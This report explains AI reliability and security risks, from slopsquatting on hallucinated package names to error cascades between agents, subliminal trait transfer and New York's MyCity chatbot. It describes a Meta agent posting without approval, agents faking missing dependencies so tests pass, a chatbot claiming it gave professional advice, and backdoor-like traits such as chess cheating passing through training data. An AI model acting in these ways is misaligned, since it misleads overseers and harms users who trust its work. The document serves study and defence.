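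Strict requirements could lead doctors to use unapproved scribes. Ontario doctors can already use scribes that aren't on the list, and Falk warns against pushing them towards consumer tools that nobody oversees. Many badly want the help, and in an evaluation of the Infoway programme, about 80% of clinicians reported a significant reduction in mental load. But Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, argue that the risks are serious enough for patients to refuse scribes. If a minimum requirement left only three approved products, some doctors would probably still buy a rejected one, though they would at least know that it had failed.

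A pass would also go out of date, because vendors can change the model behind a product at any time. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested. A purchasing agency could use its contract to require vendors to report such changes, and then run the recordings again after each one.

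## Invented software packages that programs install

Programmers usually build programs partly from *packages*, bundles of code that other people have published for common jobs such as reading PDF files or drawing charts. A *public registry* is an online collection of packages that anyone can download. The most popular are PyPI, for the programming language Python, and npm, for JavaScript. A programmer can download and install a package with one short command containing its name, and the installation itself can run the package's code.

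The independent researcher Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish a package on either registry, and that neither reviews first-time uploads. The first person to claim an unused package name gets it.

A coding agent, which writes and runs code to finish a programming task, may choose a package and install it before anyone reads the command. If the model invented the package's name, the installation usually fails. *PackMonitor*, a 2026 paper on preventing such errors, mentions broken builds and extra debugging as the usual consequences. But if somebody has published a package under the invented name, the computer may run that person's code.

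### react-codeshift

Package names follow patterns, so a model that predicts likely text can produce a plausible one. Tutorials often use a package's informal name, and a model may repeat it in an install command. In Python, the name used in the code can also differ from the name to install. For example, a program that contains "import cv2" needs the package opencv-python.

On 17 October 2025 a developer added 47 AI-written "agent skills", which are files of instructions that tell a coding agent how to do a particular job, to a public code repository. At least two of them told the agent to run react-codeshift, a package that nobody had ever published, and gave the locations of files supposedly inside it. The name probably came from two real tools: jscodeshift, which makes the same change across many files of code, and react-codemod, which makes changes specific to React, a popular library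 for building web pages.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found the name while looking for commands that refer to nonexistent packages, and he describes how it spread in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. About 100 people copied the whole repository and left the file where it was. One user copied the file into more than 30 projects, and somebody translated it into Japanese. In one copy, somebody had changed the program that fetches the package but kept the invented name. When Eriksen claimed the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained it, none of them a major project.

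He published an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to security scanners and services that copy the registry, and between one and four a day over the next five days. Downloads of an unused package normally drop to zero after the first day, so he concluded that agents were following the instructions and trying to run the tool. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who or what made each request, so people following the same file could also have made them.

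The command prompts for confirmation before installing anything, but Eriksen says agents just accept. If he is right, a model's error passed into other agents' instructions and then into install attempts with no person involved. The error did no harm because the package was empty.

### How often models invent names

*We Have a Package for You!* (2024, presented at USENIX Security 2025) reported the first large measurement, which is now mainly of historical interest. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript tasks. The models produced 576,000 code samples and named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for models that anyone could download.

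The researchers also took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the requests and never came back for 39%. Invented names are therefore not all random errors, and making a model more consistent would not necessarily remove them.

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same requests to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only downloadable model of the five, was 4.8%. The share of answers with at least one invented package was lower, at roughly 22 to 34 per 1,000.

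This suggests that the best models had improved little on the commercial models of 2024, but the comparison is rough because the two studies collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking each model which packages a task or its code required, whereas Churilov took names from install commands and import lines. Churilov's corrections also show how sensitive these counts are. An earlier version of the paper reported 127 names that all five models invented. The current version reports 104, mainly because 26 of the earlier names came from correct code in which the import name differed from the package name.

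Small models that people run on their own computers can do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, some of them tiny, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. The figure fell to 11.5% when the researchers first retrieved relevant information for the model. But retrieval reduced the rate in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language, according to Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*.

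None of these figures describes an agent that can look up names as it works. Sharma and colleagues tested two such agents on 60 programming tasks, but they measured outdated versions and gave no rate for invented names. Among runs that used the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Both agents did well when they used commands that fetch the latest version automatically. On one platform without such a command, they relied on memory and chose an outdated version every time. Looking packages up probably prevents many invented names too, but agents don't always do it.

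### Why a recurring name attracts attackers

Attackers can register a package name that an AI model has invented, so that people who follow the model's advice install the attacker's package. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*. An invented name is of little use to an attacker unless a model repeats it to many people. If several companies' models invent the same name, one package can reach users of all of them. Registration is free, so an attacker needs only a few people to install the package.

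In a 2024 test, the researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models kept inventing for a real tool. Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that the package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and that Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. Cawley (2026) reports in *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* that in July 2026 researchers found nine popular AI platforms vulnerable to an attack that uses invented package names.

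Churilov found that people had registered only 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. Churilov's list of names that all five models invented had become public by mistake, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. People registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%), but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

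### Proven and suspected cases

The best evidence of a malicious package under an AI-invented name is a single case in Churilov's data. A model invented an npm package name in April 2026, and someone later registered that name for malware, which npm removed. The timing doesn't show that the attacker got the name from a model. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test, but those attackers could have chosen the names for other reasons.

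The link to AI is weaker in the two large campaigns that security companies have called slopsquatting. The security company Koi reported the first, PhantomRaven, in October 2025. It identified 126 npm packages and said their creator had chosen the names to exploit AI hallucinations. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more, published between November 2025 and February 2026. The packages collected developers' email addresses and details of their computers.

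Many of these names are real package names with the prefix missing. A model might drop the prefix, but a hurried person might too, and Misal and Raj themselves describe some of the names as a bet that developers would drop it. The packages' author later told Endor Labs, where Misal and Raj work, that the packages were meant to show companies their weaknesses and not to do harm. Endor Labs softened its wording but still objected to the amount of data collected and the lack of notice. Durnas, who also works at Aikido, considers slopsquatting attacks likely but concedes that "we can't prove what the attackers intend with the names".

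The second campaign, in August 2026, spread malware that could infect Windows, Mac and Linux computers. OpenSourceMalware, a research group, labelled it AI slopsquatting. But Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* reports that the attacker seemed to be creating packages automatically, combining terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" with other words. The names therefore look more like the output of a script than names invented by AI models, and the connection to AI is still only suspected.

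### Why an existence check fails

Looking up a package name before installing it catches an invented name only if nobody has registered it. A package registry is an authoritative record of which names exist, but anyone can add a name to it, including the attacker. Looking up court citations worked well because a lawyer can't add an invented ruling to a case-law database.

The check can fail without any attacker. A developer who asks a model for a tool to extract tables from PDFs may get the name tabula instead of tabula-py, the package they need. PyPI has a package called tabula, but Schipper (2026) found in *Slopsquatting* that it formats plain-text tables and was last updated in November 2012.

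Such cases may be common. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector that looks up each name on PyPI and, if the package exists, uses its name and public details to decide whether to flag it. The detector flagged 179 names. Half were already on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have missed that half. These results came from small models, and over a third of the requests were designed to provoke mistakes. The detector can also be wrong, since one of the packages it flagged appears to belong to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

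Lookups also cause false alarms. A program that searches PyPI for the names in import statements may reject correct code, because a package's import name can differ from its PyPI name. Raj and Sahu's detector needed a table of known pairs, such as cv2 and opencv-python, to avoid this.

### Approved lists, pinned versions, reputation and isolation

Better checks establish who published the package and whether anyone has reviewed it, or limit what it can do once installed. They differ most in how they handle a malicious package that somebody has just registered under an invented name.

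| Control | Effect on the new malicious package | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Blocks it | Somebody must review every addition |
| Pinned version | Does not block the first installation | Old versions keep known flaws |
| Age and reputation check | Usually blocks it | An attacker can wait or build a reputation |
| Isolated installation | Lets it run, but limits what it can reach | The code may later move into the real product |

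An *approved list* contains the packages that an organisation has reviewed, and its computers are set to block all others. It would have stopped react-codeshift, as long as agents couldn't add names to it themselves. But packages depend on other packages. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) cites research that found that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 others. A list of 50 packages could therefore bring in almost 4,000 more, although many would be duplicates.

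*Pinning* means recording the exact version of a package so that later installations use the same one. This protects a team if somebody takes over a good package and publishes a bad update. It doesn't help if the first version was malicious, and even a pinned package can change if it fetches code from elsewhere, as the PhantomRaven packages did from their author's own servers. In March 2026 the author replaced the data-collecting code on one server with a harmless greeting, and the other active server stopped responding. According to Misal and Raj, this effectively ended data collection by all 88 packages without any update on npm. The author could have replaced harmless code with harmful code in the same way. To prevent this, a pin must also record a digital fingerprint of every file, including those from outside the registry.

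A *reputation check* looks at who published a package, when, and whether its source code is public. Raj and Sahu found that the number of maintainers and a link to the source code provided 82% of their detector's signal, and that a handwritten rule using only those two facts did as well as the full model. Popularity is a poor guide to whether a package is safe. Durnas reports that in early February 2026 a package called unused-imports was still getting 233 downloads a week after security researchers had confirmed it was malicious.

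A rule that rejects anything published in the past month would block some security fixes. Sharma and colleagues want agents always to use the latest release, because systems with outdated packages are four times as likely to have security problems. A sensible compromise is to wait weeks before installing an unfamiliar package and a few days before installing a new version of a trusted one, with exceptions for urgent fixes.

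*Isolated installation* limits the damage when the other checks fail. The agent works in a restricted environment, often called a sandbox, with no passwords or customer data and little network access, so any malware it installs there has little to steal. Sandboxes can have security flaws, and a developer may later copy the finished project, including the malicious package, onto a company server. Isolation is therefore most useful together with an approved list, so that the company can check the packages against it again before the project leaves the sandbox.

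### Blocking is stronger than asking

Agents may ignore a company's instruction to use approved packages. Sharma and colleagues instead used a *hook*, a small program that runs automatically before an agent's action and can block it. Their hook looks up each package when the agent tries to add it to a project, rejects any that don't exist and tells the agent to correct outdated versions. In one test, they told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. The agent complied, but the hook blocked the change.

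The hook also corrected more than 90% of the runs with outdated versions. Some failures came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which sometimes mistook a correction for an attack because the recommended releases were newer than its training data. Its software passed on the hook's message as an ordinary error, without identifying its source. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook, and this suspicion never appeared in Opus 5.5's output, so identifying the source of a message helps agents as well as people.

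An agent that can't install a package may also fake it. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, gave agents projects that required a package they had no legitimate way to get. In all 16 runs of one experiment, the agent got the project's tests to pass anyway, typically by writing a stand-in for the missing package. The surrounding software mostly recorded such runs as successes. An explicit ban in the agent's instructions reduced such workarounds to 15 of 24 runs. In a simpler system that combined a ban with a clear way to stop and report the problem, two models cheated in none of 16 runs. A block should therefore come with a way for the agent to ask for help, and passing tests should not count as proof that the right package is installed.

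### Other output that software executes

Besides install commands, models write other output that a computer may carry out, such as database queries, web pages and *shell commands*, which give instructions directly to the operating system. OWASP's rule is to treat the model like any other user, so all of this output is untrusted input. An attacker can influence it by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, but ordinary text can cause problems too.

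Suppose that a public library's chatbot helps people find books. A reader asks for novels by O'Brien, the model extracts the surname, and a program pastes it into a database query:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'
```

The database takes the apostrophe in the name as the end of the text. It then tries to read "Brien" as part of the command, and the query fails. With a different piece of text, the extra characters could form a working command that nobody intended. A *parameterised query* avoids this by sending the command and the name separately:

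```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?
value: O'Brien
```

The database now treats the whole name as a search term, whatever characters it contains. Web pages need a similar precaution, called encoding, which makes the browser display a model's text without running any code in it. For shell commands, the safest design is usually to let the model choose from a short list of permitted actions, while an ordinary program builds the command and checks details such as file locations.

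Parameterised queries don't help if the model writes the whole query, because then the command itself is untrusted, so the library should also limit what the chatbot can do. OWASP warns that faulty output does more damage when an application gives the model greater powers than its users should have. The chatbot only needs to read the catalogue, so the library can give it a database account that can't change or delete anything. A query that tries to delete every table will then fail, even if every other check missed it.

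## Errors passed from one AI agent to the next

In March 2026 a software engineer at Meta used an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted a wrong answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed it, and for almost two hours Meta staff could open company and user data that they were not authorised to see.

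The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported the incident, drawing on internal messages and an incident report. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled". According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

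In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Clayton objected to blaming the agent, saying that it "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the problem by knowing better or making other checks. The engineer knew that the answer came from a bot, because it carried a disclaimer. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* identifies the engineer as the employee who had asked the question.

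Clayton is right that the agent did not expose the data itself. An employee did, and the most obvious missing check was on that employee's change. A second engineer could have reviewed it, or an automatic test could have confirmed that ordinary accounts still couldn't open restricted data. But the agent's unauthorised post mattered too. Only the engineer who had asked for the analysis was supposed to see the answer. If the software had made the agent wait for approval before posting, that engineer might have tested the answer before passing it on.

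### Wrong figures in a chain of four agents

At Meta, a person read the agent's advice before it had any effect. In a chain of agents, one agent's output goes directly to another model, which may have no way to detect a false statement.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher takes figures from a company's official filings, and an analyst calculates changes and ratios from them. A writer turns the results into a few hundred words of prose, and a reviewer checks whether the text is consistent. The analyst, writer and reviewer receive only the previous agent's text, not the filings.

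The chain answered 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with known answers. After the researcher's step, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar illustrate the danger with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which should be $63.1 billion but appears as $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the report.

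They looked for the altered figures in two ways. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, flagged suspicious claims in each agent's text without seeing any sources. A simple program compared the numbers with the correct figures.

| Text checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
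| Reviewer's version | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Both rates fell most between the researcher and the analyst, where plain figures became calculations. The reviewer made little difference to either rate. By the end, neither method could find 82 of the 346 errors.

These percentages overstate how often errors escaped detection, because they count all 346 errors at every stage. If the writer leaves a wrong figure out of the report, no checker can find it there, and it does no harm. This probably happened often, since 39% of the errors were missing from the final report when Singh and Pawar ran the chain on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no checks.

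Singh and Pawar used the Gemini version to test where checks work best. In one set of runs, a program compared the figures with reference values after each of the first three agents and passed corrections on to the next. They call these checks *gates*. In another set, the same kind of program checked only the finished report. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors remained at the end, compared with 58.4% with the single final check and 16.2% with the three gates.

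Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the method of checking, but their experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of a check's power to act on errors. The gates differed from the final check in both. The final check could only flag errors, not correct the report, return it or hold it back, so it had almost no means of reducing the number of errors that survived.

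The gates also led to gaps in the reports. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure but did not insert the right one. The reports scored 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency with gates and 4.44 with the check at the end. Readers would presumably still prefer a gap to an invented figure.

### The Markov model

Singh and Pawar describe an error's progress as a *Markov process*, a series of steps in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state and not on how it got there. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes "invisible" in an approved report. They give each of the three transitions an "escape probability": 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. To predict how many errors survive, they multiply the three:

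0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%

Each escape probability is the miss rate of one gate. The first gate missed 24.6% of the errors (it caught 75.4%), the second missed 48.3% and the third missed 89.3%. Despite the name, these probabilities don't measure how often a fact turns into a calculation or a narrative.

The third gate flagged 10.7% of the original 346 errors, but only about a quarter of them were still in the writer's text by then. It therefore flagged roughly four in ten of the errors still there, which is worse than the first gate but much better than one in ten. Singh and Pawar take the 10.7% to mean that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative. But their calculation includes errors that had already disappeared after the earlier gates, so even a perfect third gate would have "missed" about 75%.

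Their own results can be used to test the assumption behind multiplying the gates' miss rates, which is that an error missed by one gate is no more likely than other errors to be missed by the next. The first gate missed 85 errors. If the later gates had worked independently at their stated rates, they would have caught about 48 of these, but they caught only five. All three gates together missed 23.1% of the errors, more than twice the predicted 10.6%.

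The likely reason is that the gates all used the same method. A program that fails to match a number because of its format or units will probably fail again at the next gate. Singh and Pawar partly attribute the difference between their prediction and the 16.2% that survived to gates missing reformatted numbers, but the escape probabilities already include such misses. A second check helps most if it works differently from the first, such as a person opening the filing after a program has compared the numbers.

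### One check, early or late

Suppose a company can use only one gate and the researcher makes 1,000 errors. According to the escape probabilities, a gate after the researcher would miss 246 of them and a gate after the writer would miss 893, so the gate after the researcher seems the obvious choice.

The first experiment offers a fairer comparison, because no gates had removed errors before the program checked the text. The program caught 91.9% of the errors in the researcher's notes and 65.0% in the writer's report. At these rates, an early gate would miss 81 of the 1,000 errors and a late gate would miss 350, though some of the 350 would be figures that the writer had left out of the report anyway. The early gate is still better, but by much less than in the model.

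The late gate can also be the better choice if enough errors arise after the researcher's step. Singh and Pawar inserted every error at the start, but in practice the analyst may divide the wrong numbers and the writer may invent a cause. If only 600 of the 1,000 errors come from the researcher and 400 arise later, the early gate catches 551 of the 600 and none of the 400, so 449 remain. If the late gate catches 65% of all errors, 350 remain. With these rates, the early gate is better only if the researcher makes more than about 71% of the errors.

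A company should therefore first trace a sample of its errors back through the chain to find where they arise. If most come from reading documents, it should check the extracted figures before another agent calculates with them. In the invented benefits case, the best time to compare the 24 hours with payroll was before the scoring model turned them into a score of 0.35. If errors arise throughout the chain, the company needs a check at the end that can stop the output.

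A late check could be nearly as good as an early one if every agent passed on the source of each figure, because the checker would not have to work backwards from a percentage. Singh and Pawar mention this alternative but did not test it.

### A chain that seemed to correct itself

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) got results that at first seem to contradict the snowball. They had chains of two or three models write and revise answers on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the main experiment, 250 runs used two models and 250 used three. Nobody inserted errors in these runs, so the results concern the models' own mistakes.

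The researchers split every answer into short factual claims. A program compared each claim with reference facts, and a language model judged whether the claim had support. The two assessments were combined into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The score is not the share of claims that were false, so 0.422 doesn't mean that 42% of the first answer was invented.

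The study also matched claims between one answer and the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened 19.4% and left 21.3% wrong. It made 7.3% worse, which the study calls amplification. A further 11.4% disappeared, and in 3.8% of cases the model spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim. Amplification was less common at the second handover (5.6%) than at the first (8.9%).

The improvement might partly reflect a change of model. Judging from the averages, GPT-5.3, which had the worst scores, always came first in the main runs, and Llama, which had the best, always came last in chains of three. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six possible orders. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, still better than the 0.417 it got alone. So revision apparently did help, though less than the main results suggest.

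Some of the improvement came from the chain making fewer claims. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, as the chain removed good claims along with bad ones. A single model that first retrieved relevant documents made more mistakes by the main score than the chain of three, but its factual accuracy was higher, at about 0.8.

The two studies are compatible because their later agents had different information. In *Hallucination Cascade*, each model received the original question and every earlier answer, and the questions were on topics that models' training covers well. A model can use its training to correct a mistake about photosynthesis, but it can't correct a company's costs from $71.2 billion to $63.1 billion if it has never seen the filing. The same applies to a contract's value or a patient's prescription. Adding another agent probably won't correct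 many errors of this kind unless that agent can check the original record.

### Assurances and alarms

A model may fail to examine evidence it has been given. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with models that search computer code for security flaws. Such models often receive notes from a *static analyser*, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao took functions (short sections of code) with known flaws, paired each with the version programmers had fixed, and varied only the notes. Some notes were true, and others contained a false claim that a safety check was present or missing. In every case, the model could have found out whether the notes were true by reading the function.

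False assurances did more damage than false alarms. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. The largest drop among the 11 model set-ups was 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and they raised it for the DeepSeek model, which correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms.

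The models' answers suggest why. When a note wrongly claimed that a check was missing, the DeepSeek model usually went to that line, found the check and disputed the note. It disputed at least 80% of these false alarms but perhaps only 28% of false assurances, which it often repeated as facts. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to verify each claim, however, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The main problem therefore seems to be that an assurance does not prompt the model to look. Two of the 11 set-ups did not fit this pattern, one of them because it flagged almost everything as flawed regardless of the notes.

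This matters for chains because agents often hand over work with an assurance, such as "all tests pass" or "figures verified". The reviewer in the financial chain gave such assurances without seeing a filing. If other models treat assurances as these auditors did, a false "verified" will do more harm than a false warning.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Liu and Gao initially found that rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points, but on new functions the gain shrank to about 8 points and could have been chance. Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One call to the model checked every note against the code, and a second call did the audit with a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by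 only 6 points, which was not statistically significant. In earlier trials, removing the refuted notes had helped less than showing that they were wrong.

### A tool's finding and a radiologist's

The apparent source of a false statement may also matter. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) gave four Claude models 20 medical images, each with a yes-or-no question. Each model answered from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. They counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

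Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the four, abandoned 1 of 13 correct answers after the tool's false finding and 10 of 13 after the radiologist's. Haiku 4.5, the smallest, abandoned 83% of its correct answers after the tool's false finding and 89% after the radiologist's.

These results don't yet show that models rely more on doctors than on machines. The radiologist's sentence was ordinary text in the conversation, while the tool's finding came as structured data and only if the model called the tool. Sonnet 5 didn't call the tool in 7 of 15 cases, so it never received the false finding in those cases and looked more resistant than it was. The sample is also tiny. Roy and colleagues planned for 251 cases and present the study as a pilot.

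Opus 5's resistance to the tool may not show good judgement either. In 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false, so it seems to have mostly ignored the tool. That protects it from false findings but also keeps it from using true ones to correct its own mistakes, and it was right about only 72% of the images by itself.

The models' explanations would not have helped an auditor, because they almost never mentioned any conflict with the false finding and usually cited the image as the reason for the new answer. In one case, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as normally curved, then reported that the curve was gone after the radiologist's supposed remark. Anyone who read only the second answer would have seen a confident description of the image. A system can expose such reversals by saving the model's first answer before it receives anyone else's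 opinion, and sending the case to a person if its later answer differs.

Agents usually write to one another in ordinary prose, which resembles the radiologist's sentence more than the tool's data. If form explains much of the difference, an agent's guess may become more persuasive once another agent repeats it as a plain statement. To separate the effect of form from that of source, Roy and colleagues propose an experiment that presents a tool's finding in prose and a doctor's opinion through a tool.

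### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also influence another model without conversing with it. Developers often train a *student* model on text written by a *teacher* model, partly because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. They can filter out false or offensive text first. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that some of the teacher's traits can reach the student despite this filtering, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

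*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then train a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. Although its training data contained only lists of numbers, the student names cats more often than it did before the training.

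One explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student that started from the same model can imitate those choices by shifting its internal activity in the same direction as the teacher's, which also gives it the teacher's liking for cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that researchers could predict which traits would transfer by adding the teacher's shift directly to a model and seeing whether the trait appeared.

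In the original experiments, traits passed only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. A liking for owls, for example, did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later results are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. A Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. The same paper cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a trait passed between different model families through ordinary language. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer between two models can work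 better in one direction than the other. Using a student from another company therefore lowers the risk but does not remove it.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it only with LoRA, a common training method that needs little compute because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it vanished when they trained the whole model. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues tested only open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

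Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that behaviour more worrying than a taste for cats can pass from teacher to student in the same way. They altered a teacher so that it would cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces, and trained students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on numbers alone, the student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with the same women's names and to none of those with men's names.

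Some of these experiments gave the student more information than a developer would normally use. In the chess test, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next pieces of text, not just from the numbers the teacher had picked. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on a difficult calculation, the student learned part of it from the probabilities but only the answer format from the text. Text alone was enough to pass on a simpler skill, as training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised students' accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

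A judge model, which scores another model's output, may pass on traits too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained student models with a judge's scores as the reward. They found that a student could pick up a trait of the judge without ever training on the judge's text. The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed the differences between judges' scores. They could not establish transfer for most combinations of trait and student, so it seems less dependable than transfer through text.

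A filter that examines one item at a time can't reliably prevent this, because no single list of numbers is false or improper. Developers can instead record which model produced each set of training data, so that they can avoid teacher models with known faults and trace faults that appear later. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that detects and blocks the transfer without making the student model worse at its task. It also reports the effect in eight new kinds of training task, so the effect isn't limited to number lists.

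The finished student also needs testing, but the results can depend on the test conditions. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student was trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which states the model's name and maker. The trained student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instruction and 13% without it, not far above the 9% before training. A developer who tested it only without the instruction could easily have missed the change.

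## Chatbots that give unlawful advice, and checking answers against written rules

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners follow the city's rules. Five months later, reporters found that people who took its advice would often break the law.

The figures in the financial reports could only be checked against a company's filings, but the city publishes many of its own rules, so software could in principle check every answer against them before anyone reads it. Several research groups have built such software, and Amazon sells a version. This kind of software can block nearly all wrong answers, but in the most detailed test so far it also blocked most of the right ones.

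### MyCity

The chatbot was part of a project called MyCity and ran on Microsoft's cloud service. The city promised that it would provide information from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. A housing expert and reporters at the investigative newsroom The Markup asked the chatbot ordinary questions for *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2024, republished 2026).

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
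|---|---|---|
| May landlords refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | Yes | No, except in small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
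| Do any limits on rent apply? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised homes |

The mistakes were easy to reproduce. The chatbot once gave a reporter the right answer about vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got a wrong answer. A lawyer with a list of 20 common questions could probably have found most of these errors before the launch. Citing sources did not prevent errors. Quartz reports that the chatbot cited the city's information on payroll and tip reporting when it wrongly said employers could take tips.

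Nobody knows whether anyone acted on the advice. The city said the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers and kept it online, adding a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that when The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. Later that week, Entrepreneur found that the city had corrected some answers, but the chatbot still told shops they could refuse cash.

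Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. He was looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The title of City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) indicates that the city has not abandoned AI.

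### Who pays for wrong advice

Shortly before the investigation appeared, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned a recent case about an Air Canada chatbot. "That can't happen to government," he told a panel.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim, in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The answer linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but the airline refused.

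Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

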